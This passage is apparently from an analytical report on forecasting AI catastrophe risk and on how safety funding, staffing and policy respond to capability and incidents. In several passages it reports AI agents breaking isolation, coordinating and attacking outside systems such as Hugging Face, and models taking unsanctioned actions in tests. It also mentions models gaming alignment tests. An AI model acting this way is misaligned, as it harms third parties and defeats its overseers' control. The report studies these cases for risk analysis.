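It also describes the forecast as conditional on a fixed policy and a fixed allocation to safety. A high rate of observed misbehaviour might lead companies to move resources from building AI to controlling it, which the model leaves out. EleutherAI's equations allow a rough estimate of how much that matters. If developers increased their monitoring effort in proportion to the misbehaviour they observed, starting from today's rate of about 2.5%, the uncooperative share would settle at about 10% instead of 25%, with monitoring effort nearly three times as high as now. The 25% estimate therefore depends partly on assuming that developers don't increase their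 effort in this way, even though monitoring does respond within the model.

### When competitors determine the response

Safety effort also depends on what rivals do. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance of doom but slows the company down. Each company chooses what is best for itself given the others' choices, so safety effort results from those choices rather than from an equation that fixes it for each level of capability.

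A much simpler race with invented payoffs shows how this works. Each of $n$ companies puts a fraction $s$ of its resources into speed. Its chance of winning is its share of all the effort on speed, and if it wins, its AI causes a catastrophe with probability $s$. A safe win is worth $V$ to the winner, and a catastrophe costs every company $D$. If all companies choose their best response to one another, they end up with

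$$s = \frac{(1 - 1/n)\,V}{(2 - 1/n)\,V + D}$$

| Companies | Value of a safe win, $V$ | Cost of a catastrophe, $D$ | Risk of catastrophe, $s$ | Expected payoff for each company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 20.0% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 25.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 28.6% | −0.14 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 34.8% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 16.7% | −0.33 |

With five companies in the third row, each expects to lose 0.14 by racing. A company that quit would expect to lose 0.29, because it would give up the prize and still suffer if another company caused a catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same pattern in their fuller model, where companies above a critical market size race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of doom once AGI arrives depends on whether the market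 is above or below that size.

More capable AI would probably raise both the value of winning and the harm from a catastrophe. If both double in the simple race, companies don't change their behaviour. If only the value of winning doubles, they cut safety's share of their resources from 71% to 65%, and if only the harm triples, they raise it from 71% to 83%. So the same increase in capability can raise or lower safety effort, depending on whether it makes AI look more profitable or more dangerous. A response function estimated while the danger was growing faster than the profits would predict safety effort wrongly once that was no longer true, or once two of the companies merged.

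Other models of racing suggest that the response can change abruptly. According to Gan, the economists Fudenberg and Koh found that a low risk of disaster can keep two companies racing indefinitely, while a high risk rules racing out. They also found that companies find it harder to slow down together if they can hide their capabilities.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race in which participants could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely in each round. Their choices depended on whether they were ahead and on what the opponent had just done, and those who began unsafely tended to continue that way. The game was simple and had none of the boards, investors or regulators that influence a real company, but it suggests that a developer might respond to the same increase in capability with more safety work when it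 is leading and less when it is behind.

In a race, then, the natural things to hold fixed are payoffs and institutions, such as the number of companies, their resources and the laws they face. A forecaster can change one of these and work out the new level of effort. In the simple race with five companies, for example, the risk falls from 28.6% to 17.4% if a law imposes an additional loss of 1 on the company responsible for a catastrophe.

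*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that liability could deter AI releases that might end in extinction, even though no court would be left to collect the money. Survivable disasters and existential ones come from the same failure to align AI, and a company can't know in advance which it will cause. The threat of paying for a survivable disaster would therefore also deter releases that might cause an existential one. I expect this to depend heavily on whether the company thinks it could pay, since bankruptcy limits what it can lose.

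### How far back to go

Payoffs and institutions change too. Voters elect governments that care more or less about safety, companies lobby, and AI systems may come to influence the officials who regulate them. A modeller could add an equation for how the response function changes, but that equation also depends on further causes, and so on. If the modeller includes every cause, nothing is held fixed and the result is an unconditional forecast like Ord's one in six.

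Every causal model has exogenous variables, which it takes as given. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take the planner's preferences as given, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do the same with the structure of the market. In the model of risk ceilings described earlier, Gan treats the foreign rival as exogenous and represents it by a fixed limit on delay. Taking a variable as given is reasonable if the change in capabilities would have little effect on it during the forecast period. A country's constitution may meet this test over five years, but the number of frontier developers or public mood may not.

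The modeller can also go back one step further and check how much the answer changes. In the small model, replacing frozen effort with the response $E = C$ lowers the five-year risk from 22.7% to 9.5%. If the response weakens by 20% a year, perhaps because people get used to the danger or companies lobby against regulation, effort is 1, 1.6, 2.6, 4.1 and 6.6 units, and the risk is 12.8%. If the response strengthens by 20% a year instead, the risk is 7.5%. The modeller can go back another step and let the weakening slow down. If each year's percentage decline is a fifth smaller than the last, the risk is 12.2%.

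The first step changed the estimate by 13.2 percentage points, the next by 3.3 and the last by 0.6. A modeller with these results could stop there, since other uncertainties, such as how knowledge reduces the hazard, are far larger than 0.6 points. If the modeller has no evidence about how the response will change, reporting the range from 7.5% to 12.8% is more informative than adding another equation.

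The steps don't always get smaller, because a response can also collapse. Suppose people respond normally for two years, and then a new government bans all safety work, including by companies. Effort is zero from the third year on, and the five-year risk is 27.4%, higher than with effort frozen at one unit. A forecaster who considers only small yearly changes to the response function would miss this possibility, so it has to be considered separately. If it has a probability of 10% and people otherwise respond as usual, the overall risk is 11.3%.

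## Measuring how safety effort has responded so far

The small model has so far used invented response functions, and its five-year risk ranges from 9.5% to 22.7% depending on which one is chosen. Developers, donors and governments have been reacting to AI for years, so a modeller can look at what they did, but the record is thin. Public data cover donors, research staff and conference papers reasonably well but hardly cover companies' own safety spending, and the best-documented series of incidents and reactions falls within the second half of 2026.

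### Size, delay, trigger and persistence

A modeller needs to know how large the response is, how long it takes, what sets it off and how long it lasts. One simple equation has a place for each:

$$E_t = C_{t-d}^{\,\varepsilon} + b\,(I_{t-1} + \rho\,I_{t-2} + \rho^2 I_{t-3} + \cdots)$$

Capability $C$ raises effort $E$ after a delay of $d$ years. The exponent $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which effort rises when capability rises by 1%. Each incident $I$ adds $b$ units of effort the next year, and a share $\rho$ of the addition survives each year after that.

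Effort keeps pace with capability if $\varepsilon = 1$. If $\varepsilon = 0.5$, effort only doubles when capability quadruples. Effort still grows every year, so companies could truthfully announce record safety budgets, but without incidents the small model's hazard rate rises from 2.0% to 5.2% over the five years. The effect of an incident also depends on how much of the added effort persists. An incident that initially adds one unit of effort adds 3.4 units in total over five years if 80% of the increase survives each year, and 1.2 units if only 20% does.

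Developers can respond to a capability before it causes harm, but they can respond to an incident only after someone notices it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during tests. The company disclosed three on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. If it had found more, a chart of incidents by disclosure date would have shown an increase caused by the wider search rather than by greater danger.

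### Donations, staff, papers and compute

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by the charitable funding platform Manifund, is the broadest public list of donors. Its figures for thirteen funders total about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, a 3.3-fold rise.

The 2026 total is uncertain. More than half of it is the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has allocated to catastrophic risks in general. It also includes $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November. Some money is counted twice because funders give through one another, and the lack of 2025 figures for two funders exaggerates the growth. Manifund could trace about $527 million of Coefficient's grants in the first ten months of 2026, including several that are missing from its public database.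 That is only 29% more than the $409 million it found for all of 2025.

Funders have trouble predicting their own response too. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports work on existential risk from AI, expected its main 2026 round to distribute $14–28 million, but it recommended $63 million after a second large donor joined.

Safety funding may depend on investor enthusiasm rather than danger. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its budget can rise and fall with investors' enthusiasm for AI, even if the systems are just as dangerous. A modeller who fitted donations to capability during a boom would miss this.

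Staff numbers have grown more slowly. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. The number of technical researchers rose from 300 to 600, and the number of people in non-technical work such as governance rose from 100 to 500. A commenter objected that the count leaves out dozens of organisations. If so, the totals are too low, but the estimated growth rate is wrong only if the missing organisations grew at a different rate.

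Safety papers made up 1.5% of the papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025. At the two conferences that had announced their 2026 papers, the share was 8.3%. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, so the line between safety papers and others is imprecise. The share grew fastest in 2024, one to two years after the release of ChatGPT, which is a plausible delay for people to change topic, do the research and get it accepted. Most of the growth came from outside the dedicated safety organisations and their funders. These groups were involved in 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 but only 150 of the 954 that the analysis could check in 2026. This fits Shah's expectation in 2019 that researchers outside the field would take up problems as they appeared, but they may not take up every problem. Of 2,328 safety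 papers since 2019, 657 are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 9 are about control, which means keeping a model safe even if it is misaligned.

No comparable series exists for the share of compute that goes to safety. The 5% in Gan's model is an assumption about what companies do, and no company publishes figures that would confirm it. Donated compute is easier to track. In October 2026, Nvidia committed $250 million worth of compute over five years to research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents.

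One usable measure of capability is the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in March 2025 that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of effort's yearly growth factor by the logarithm of capability's gives $\varepsilon$. For staff, this is $\ln 1.4 / \ln 3.3 \approx 0.3$.

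| Measure of effort | Period | Growth per year | Implied $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations, with expected giving for 2026 | 2025–26 | 3.3-fold | 1.0 |
| Coefficient Giving's traceable grants | 2025–26 | 1.3-fold | 0.2 |
| Safety staff | 2022–25 | 1.4-fold | 0.3 |
| Number of safety papers | 2023–25 | 2.7-fold | 0.8 |
| Safety's share of papers | 2023–25 | 2.0-fold | 0.6 |

Effort has clearly grown on every measure. Only the most generous one suggests that it has kept pace.

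The exponents are rough. Those in the donation rows assume that capability kept doubling every seven months into 2026. If it has been doubling every four months instead, they fall to about 0.6 and 0.1. Task length is also a stand-in for danger, and a different stand-in would give different exponents. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

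### From the Hugging Face break-in to the White House accord

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* dates the news to the week of 20–26 July, and the delays below are measured from that week.

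| Date | Step | Days after the news |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2026 | US government suspends foreigners' access to two Anthropic models | Before |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning | 23–29 |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October | 56–62 |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | 65–71 |
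| 31 December | Deadline for the companies to form safety teams and hire outside auditors | 158–164 |
| 1 January 2027 | New York and Illinois laws take effect | 159–165 |

The pause dates come from an August Axios story, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, and from OpenAI's November publication, *Managing frontier AI risk*. Reuters reported the auditing deadline in a December story, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

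The pauses look like responses to incidents. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning after a wave of misalignment incidents. OpenAI said the immediate cause of the September pause was that a research model had gained limited internet access. The Hugging Face break-in may have made the company quicker to act, but we can't tell by how much from a single case.

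The UK AI Security Institute also changed its testing practice. On 4 August, it reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as it usually did in cybersecurity tests. By 23 October, when Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared, giving models internet access in these tests was no longer its usual practice.

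Some measures were responses to capability rather than to incidents. Anthropic voluntarily held back an earlier Mythos model, and the US government issued its June directive before the break-in, so the directive can't have been a reaction to it.

The state laws would probably have come without the break-in. California's has been in force since January 2026, New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, and Illinois's governor signed a bill in July 2026 that legislators must have started on well before the break-in. Outside assessment was also under way already. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so the deeper access that Anthropic gave METR in October continued work that had begun five months before the break-in. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's doubled round was under way before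 the break-in too. The fund announced its choices on 30 September, but applications had closed in April.

The White House accord's timing is consistent with a reaction to the summer's incidents, but capabilities were also rising quickly, and either could have brought the companies and the government together. A modeller who attributes the whole accord to the break-in will overestimate $b$.

The delay also depends on which step counts as the response. OpenAI took about a month to announce a pause. The accord took over two months to sign, and the audits promised in it will take longer. New York's law takes effect about 19 months after the legislature passed it, and the annual audits in Illinois's law don't begin until 2028. In a model with yearly steps, a company's emergency measures are almost immediate, while a law lags by one or two years.

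The pauses were short. If capability doubles every seven months, an eleven-day halt leaves it less than 4% below where it would otherwise have been. The September pause was also partial. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) lists two OpenAI releases during it, GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. The lasting change is that OpenAI now trains its strongest models without live internet access. Counting days of pause would miss that change, and counting announcements would give a two-week halt the same weight as a permanent rule.

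In the same year, however, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, so a fitted response function has to allow for a fall in effort, or at least in promised effort.

### What forecasters expect governments to do

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. If each date means the end of the year, the yearly chance of a first restriction, assuming none has happened yet, is about 11% until 2028, 18% in the next two years and 16% from then until 2034. Experts therefore expect governments to respond eventually, but they are very unsure when.

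Knowing how those chances change with capability would be more useful for estimating the response function, but LEAP reports no split by AI progress scenario for this question. If experts had given 30% by 2030 in a slow-progress world and 70% in a rapid one, a modeller could have used the difference to estimate how strongly governments respond to capability. A single 50% forecast is compatible both with that split and with governments that ignore capability.

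Forecasters who expected an early restriction saw Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough to restrict, while those who expected a late one thought that voluntary restraint by companies would take the place of government action. If the second group is right, the two partly substitute for each other, and a modeller who adds them will overstate the total response.

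In June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued its directive cutting off every foreign user of two leading models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive did not count under LEAP's question because Anthropic had already released both models. A modeller who used that question to measure government response would have recorded no response that month.

LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period under different scenarios for AI progress. The median forecast was 0.08% by 2030 if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, rising to 2% and 10% by 2100. These forecasts include the effects of people's responses, and some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before one could become that large. The risk under rapid progress is about 12 times the risk under slow progress by 2030, but only 5 times by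 2100. The ratio could fall because safety work catches up when progress is rapid, but it could equally fall because slow progress still leads to dangerous AI later in the century.

Large warnings may be rare. Experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, they gave a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031, so the overall chance of one by 2031 is about 15%. A response function that relies on disasters of this size to raise effort would have very little effect in most five-year forecasts.

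### Low risk because capabilities are limited

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, partly because the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and partly because safeguards would probably stop harm from many kinds of misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

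Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 2% chance of both being able to cause a catastrophe and trying to, and that safeguards would fail to stop it half the time. The risk is then 1%. If more capable successors raise the 2% to 40% and the safeguards stay the same, the risk rises to 20%. To keep it at 1%, the safeguards would have to fail only one time in forty. So a low rating today is compatible with a high frozen-effort estimate, and a company can't take several years of low ratings as evidence that its current level of safety work is enough.

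According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in its first risk report to "low" in its second. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review on Anthropic's report alone and described the review as relatively lightweight, so it can't be used to determine how fast the safeguards would have to improve.

METR had much better access in its later work, but outsiders were left with the same difficulty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had also updated that threshold since the previous report. If a developer and its reviewer can disagree about whether a threshold has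 been crossed, and the threshold can change, then a forecaster can't tell from the developer's rule when effort will rise, even if the developer follows it faithfully. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

### A range for the response

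More effort also doesn't guarantee more protection. According to the same blog post on Anthropic's report, one of the company's classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. An outsider counting safeguards during that time would have included one that was not fully working. Cotra warns that developers may be training their models to do well on alignment tests without making them safer, and that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to check. In a survey covered by Axios' article on catastrophic risks, 272 experts thought mitigations would make the harms less severe but still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for several kinds of risk.

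One large break-in and a handful of reactions are too little data to estimate $b$ or $\rho$ with any confidence. The longer series support values of $\varepsilon$ from about 0.2 to 1, and the 2026 dates support delays from a few weeks to about two years. In the small model, with no incidents and first-year effort at one unit, these assumptions give the following five-year risks.

| Growth of effort | No delay | One-year delay | Two-year delay |
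|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 19.6% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 15.1% | 18.3% | 20.6% |
| $\varepsilon = 1$ | 9.5% | 14.1% | 18.5% |

The record so far therefore rules out very little. Safety effort is unlikely to stay frozen, since every series has grown, but if it responds weakly or two years late, the risk is still at least 18.5%, not far below the 22.7% for frozen effort. The 9.5% figure requires effort to keep pace without delay, and the only series that suggests it is doing so consists largely of money that donors have not yet spent.

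If only half of all effort produces useful knowledge, the risk with $\varepsilon = 1$ and no delay rises from 9.5% to 15.7%, and the risk with frozen effort rises to 34.3%. A modeller who has only budgets and headcounts should run the model with and without this halving, because budgets and headcounts would not show that a classifier had stopped covering part of what it was meant to catch.

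## Choosing a counterfactual for the decision at hand and reporting it

So many response functions fit the record that a forecaster can rarely defend a single figure as "the" risk from AI. It is easier to say which figure is relevant to a particular decision. For example, a legislator comparing two laws needs a different figure than a donor considering leaving the field.

### One example with five ways of setting effort

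The following example is simpler than the small model and has three periods, in which capability $C$ is 1, 2 and 4. The hazard in each period is $0.05 \times C/E$, where $E$ is effort in that period. Effort works immediately and builds no stock of knowledge. If effort stays at 1, the hazards are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, which add up to 0.35, so the risk is $1 - \exp(-0.35) = 29.5\%$. The last column shows the results if AI advances twice as fast, so that capability is 1, 4 and 16.

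| Effort | Capability 1, 2, 4 | Capability 1, 4, 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at 1 | 29.5% | 65.0% |
| 1, 1.41 and 2, whatever happens | 19.8% | 44.6% |
| Follows the square root of capability | 19.8% | 29.5% |
| Matches capability one period late | 22.1% | 36.2% |
| Matches capability at once | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The second and third rows agree in the first column because the square roots of 1, 2 and 4 are 1, 1.41 and 2. When capability speeds up, effort rises to 1, 2 and 4 in the third row but not in the second.

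### Which question each figure answers

Freezing effort in the model shows how much the risk depends on effort that people have yet to make. If effort would otherwise follow the square root of capability, that future effort lowers the risk by 29.5 − 19.8 = 9.7 percentage points. Like the projections in Report 9, a freeze is useful as a warning, but it doesn't help an insurer or a civil-defence planner, who has to prepare for the risk people will actually face.

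To compare policies, a forecaster should fix a rule for how effort responds to capability. Suppose one law would make effort match capability but take a period to come into force, while a second would immediately make effort follow the square root of capability. Over three periods, the risk is 22.1% under the first law and 19.8% under the second. If a fourth period is added, with capability at 8, the first law becomes the better one, with a risk of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. The forecaster should therefore use the same capability path and end date for both rules.

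Rules that are compared with each other also need the same reference scenario. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* compares all its rules with one full-speed scenario, and describes the results as conditional on that scenario, not as estimated probabilities of catastrophe. One rule moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly early. If full speed carries a 75% risk, the rule cuts it to 51%, and if full speed carries a 25% risk, the rule cuts it to 14%. These are reductions of 24 and 11 percentage points, but in both cases the rule removes about half of the cumulative hazard, so a regulator who doubts the 75% figure can still learn from the proportional reduction.

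Forecasting the risk and estimating how faster progress would change it both require a response function. With the square-root response, faster progress adds 9.7 percentage points to the risk. It adds 24.8 points if effort keeps its old path by date, and 35.5 if effort is frozen. If effort matches capability at once, faster progress adds nothing, and in the earlier example of safety that improves with technology, it lowered the risk. A forecaster who doesn't know the response can weight several by their probability. With a 50% chance of the square-root response, 30% of late matching and 20% of immediate matching, the forecast at the slower pace is 19.3%.

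None of these figures gives the value of one organisation's work. To estimate that, the forecaster has to imagine the organisation gone and let everyone else react, as Shah did with longtermists.

### What one group's effort is worth

If a group adds 10% to total effort in every period, it removes about 9% of the cumulative hazard, whatever the hazard is. Measured against the freeze, the risk falls by 2.3 points. With the square-root response it falls by 1.6 points, because other people's efforts have already removed part of the hazard that the group would otherwise have reduced. If the others also cut back by half of what the group adds, the risk falls by 0.8 points.

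Even this comparison understates the freeze's error, because 10% of a growing total takes more effort than 10% of a constant one. A donor who can fund 0.1 units of effort in each period achieves 2.3 points under the freeze, 1.1 with the square-root response, and 0.6 if others cut back by half. Compared with the last case, the freeze overstates this donor's contribution about fourfold.

As with the safety law in the small model, crediting a group with the whole gap between the freeze and the forecast is a much larger error. Suppose the group supplies a fifth of all effort. If it leaves and nobody replaces it, the risk rises by 4.3 points, from 19.8% to 24.1%. If others replace half of the lost effort, the risk rises by 1.9 points. A fundraising leaflet that credited the group with the full 9.7-point gap would overstate its contribution fivefold in the second case.

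Charities that fund health programmes in poor countries have had to deal with this problem for years. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) gives the example of a charity that buys $5,000 worth of pills, which leads a government to spend another $5,000 handing them out. The pills save 1,000 lives. Otherwise the government's money would have saved 250 lives in some other way. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, had counted such cases in three ways over the years:

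- Dividing all the spending by all the lives gives $10 per life.
- Discounting the government's money by half, because its other use was half as effective, gives $7.50.
- Counting only the charity's money, and subtracting the 250 lives, gives about $6.67.

GiveWell settled on the last because it compares the world with the charity to the world without it. This requires estimating what everyone else would have done, which GiveWell admits involves more guesswork than most of its work. In 2018 it estimated that the chance of a marginal programme going unfunded without the charity was about 70% for one kind of malaria medicine and 40% for bednets, which had more alternative funders. If the same chances applied to the group that supplies a fifth of safety effort, and anyone who replaced its work replaced all of it, the group's expected contribution would be 3.0 points at 70% and 1.7 at 40%.

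Claims about AI safety rarely include such a probability. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says that safety organisations such as Redwood Research "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the Hugging Face break-in, and Coefficient had given it $36 million the previous November. Berger's claim is plausible, but it is about a world with no philanthropic support at all. It doesn't follow that Redwood would have closed without Coefficient, or that OpenAI would have found nobody else to do the analysis.

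Withdrawing funders one at a time may not show what they contribute together. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If only one withdraws, the other pays, so each donor's counterfactual contribution is zero. If both withdraw, the charity gets nothing. Both answers are correct, but an adviser to Alice needs the first and an adviser to Alice and Bob together needs the second.

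A company can apply the same reasoning to itself. Anthropic argues in the July 2026 version of its policy that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. Gan finds that rivals would slow down too, though by less, which weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. An economist would also ask what the company's staff would do, and how its chips would be used, after it left.

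### How far others cut back

The assumption that others cut back by half is within the range economists have found for charities, but that range is wide. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni 2019) reviews studies of how private giving changes when a government funds a charity. An early study found that donations fell by about half the amount of the grant. A later study of more than 8,000 American charities found a fall of about three quarters, and one of 13,000 Canadian charities found close to 100%. In the American study, 70% of the effect came from charities fundraising less once they had the grant. A safety organisation with a large new grant might likewise stop looking for other donors.

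Andreoni also warns of a bias in the opposite direction. After a natural disaster, the government and private donors both give more to the Red Cross, so grants appear to attract donations. An AI incident could likewise raise safety spending by both governments and donors. A British study partly avoided this bias by comparing charities whose applications for lottery money had received similar scores. The winners' other income did not shrink to cancel out the grant, and small charities seemed to attract additional money.

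Estimates of how government funding affects private funding depend heavily on the method. In the meta-analysis *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), an extra dollar of government support is associated with 64 cents less in donations in experiments, but 6 cents more in other data. Research spending may be a closer parallel to AI safety than charity is. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found that a 10% increase in government-funded research and development (R&D) led companies to raise their own R&D spending by 5–6%.

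In the three-period example with the square-root response, the 10% addition is worth 0.4 points if others cut back by three quarters of that amount and nothing if they cut back by all of it. If others instead add another half of that amount, it is worth 2.3 points, the same as when measured against the freeze. So a freeze doesn't always overstate a group's contribution. A group that develops a method which governments later pay for may deserve more credit than it gets under a freeze, and GiveWell says its calculations leave out this long-term effect.

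The blog post *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, written after the Hugging Face break-in, argues that much AI safety work may lead others to cut back their own safety efforts by nearly as much as it adds. It gives two mechanisms. First, AI companies spend on safety until another dollar there brings them no more commercial benefit than a dollar spent on capabilities. If outsiders do work that protects a company's brand or keeps it out of court, the company can do less of it and spend the savings on capabilities. Second, warning signs make people more aware of danger and prompt more safety effort, which then reduces both the warning signs and the awareness. Work that prevents visible accidents may therefore replace effort that the accidents would have prompted.

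Neither mechanism applies to all safety work. The post exempts ambitious alignment research and ways to verify treaties, because companies have little commercial reason to fund this work and it does little to prevent early warning signs. The post also acknowledges that the second mechanism is slow and irregular, so effort can stay above or below its usual level for some time.

How much safety work a company would do without outside funding depends on who bears the harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that lose money when the AI they use fails. These businesses will pay more for a safer model, which gives its developer a reason to invest in safety. The paper leaves out catastrophic risk, for which the incentive is probably much weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest when harms are spread over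 many people, come late or are hard to trace. An outside funder should therefore expect a company to cut back its own work a lot if the funding is for tests of customer-service errors, and less if it is for research on how models might deceive their developers.

Developers can also respond to safety work by taking more risk. *Notes on risk compensation* explains that this can offset some, all or more than all of the work's benefit. If a 10% increase in safety effort leads a developer to deploy systems that are 10% more capable, $C/E$ stays the same and so does the risk. If the developer deploys systems that are 15% more capable, the safety work has increased the risk.

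### Jones and the risk without mitigation

Someone deciding how much to spend in total needs another baseline. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million value that US government agencies put on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. How much of this a country should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

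Jones assumes a single danger that arrives after ten years. If the country spends a share $s$ of its GDP on mitigation in each of those years, the risk is

$$\delta(s) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha s}$$

where $\delta_0$ is the risk with no mitigation at all, $\varphi$ is the part of it that spending can remove, and $\alpha$ is the effectiveness of spending. In the main case, $\delta_0$ is 1%, spending can remove half of it, and each full year's GDP halves what is still removable. The formula then becomes $0.5\% + 0.5\% \times 2^{-10s}$.

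| Risk with no mitigation, $\delta_0$ | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |

The 1% and the 0.67% describe the same technology, but only the 1% should be used as $\delta_0$. Suppose a forecaster correctly expects the country to spend 15.8% of GDP on mitigation and publishes the resulting risk forecast of 0.67%. If a finance ministry then enters 0.67% as $\delta_0$, the formula gives spending of about 11.5% of GDP. This is too low because the 0.67% already includes the benefit of the mitigation the ministry is deciding whether to fund. If the country spends only 11.5%, the risk will be 0.73%, not the forecast 0.67%.

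The opposite mistake is possible too, because Jones also writes the best level of spending as

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta(s) \times V$$

where $\eta$ is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and $V$ is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. This version uses the risk that remains after spending. In the main case the three factors are 0.275, 0.67% and about 102, which gives 15.8%. Anyone who puts in 1% instead gets about 22%.

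Jones cites survey results as evidence of danger, with medians of 5% or 10% depending on the question. These are mostly plain forecasts, so they probably understate $\delta_0$. A frozen-effort estimate would be a better input, at least in Jones's formula. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts current spending on AI safety at close to 0% of GDP, and in Jones's main case spending 0.01% of GDP would remove less than a thousandth of the removable risk. But the first few billion dollars may well reduce risk far more than Jones's smooth curve implies, because they pay for the easiest precautions. In that case, today's effort already prevents a good deal of risk, and the risk with no mitigation is higher than the frozen-effort estimate.

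The meaning of zero mitigation is also unclear. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, doubts that mitigation can be separated from AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how developers build AI. If training on human preferences counts as mitigation, a world with no mitigation has no modern chatbots and perhaps much less risk. Lashkari adds that spending in the model is a single decision made in advance, whereas people will learn about the danger and can change their spending.

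To account for uncertainty about the inputs, Jones runs the model 10 million times with different values. Recommended spending averages 8.1% of GDP and is zero in about a third of the runs, because the danger is small or spending barely reduces it. In an article by Gilson (2026), Jones says spending should be far above its current level and at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. This conclusion holds even with large errors in $\delta_0$, but a recommendation for a specific budget would not.

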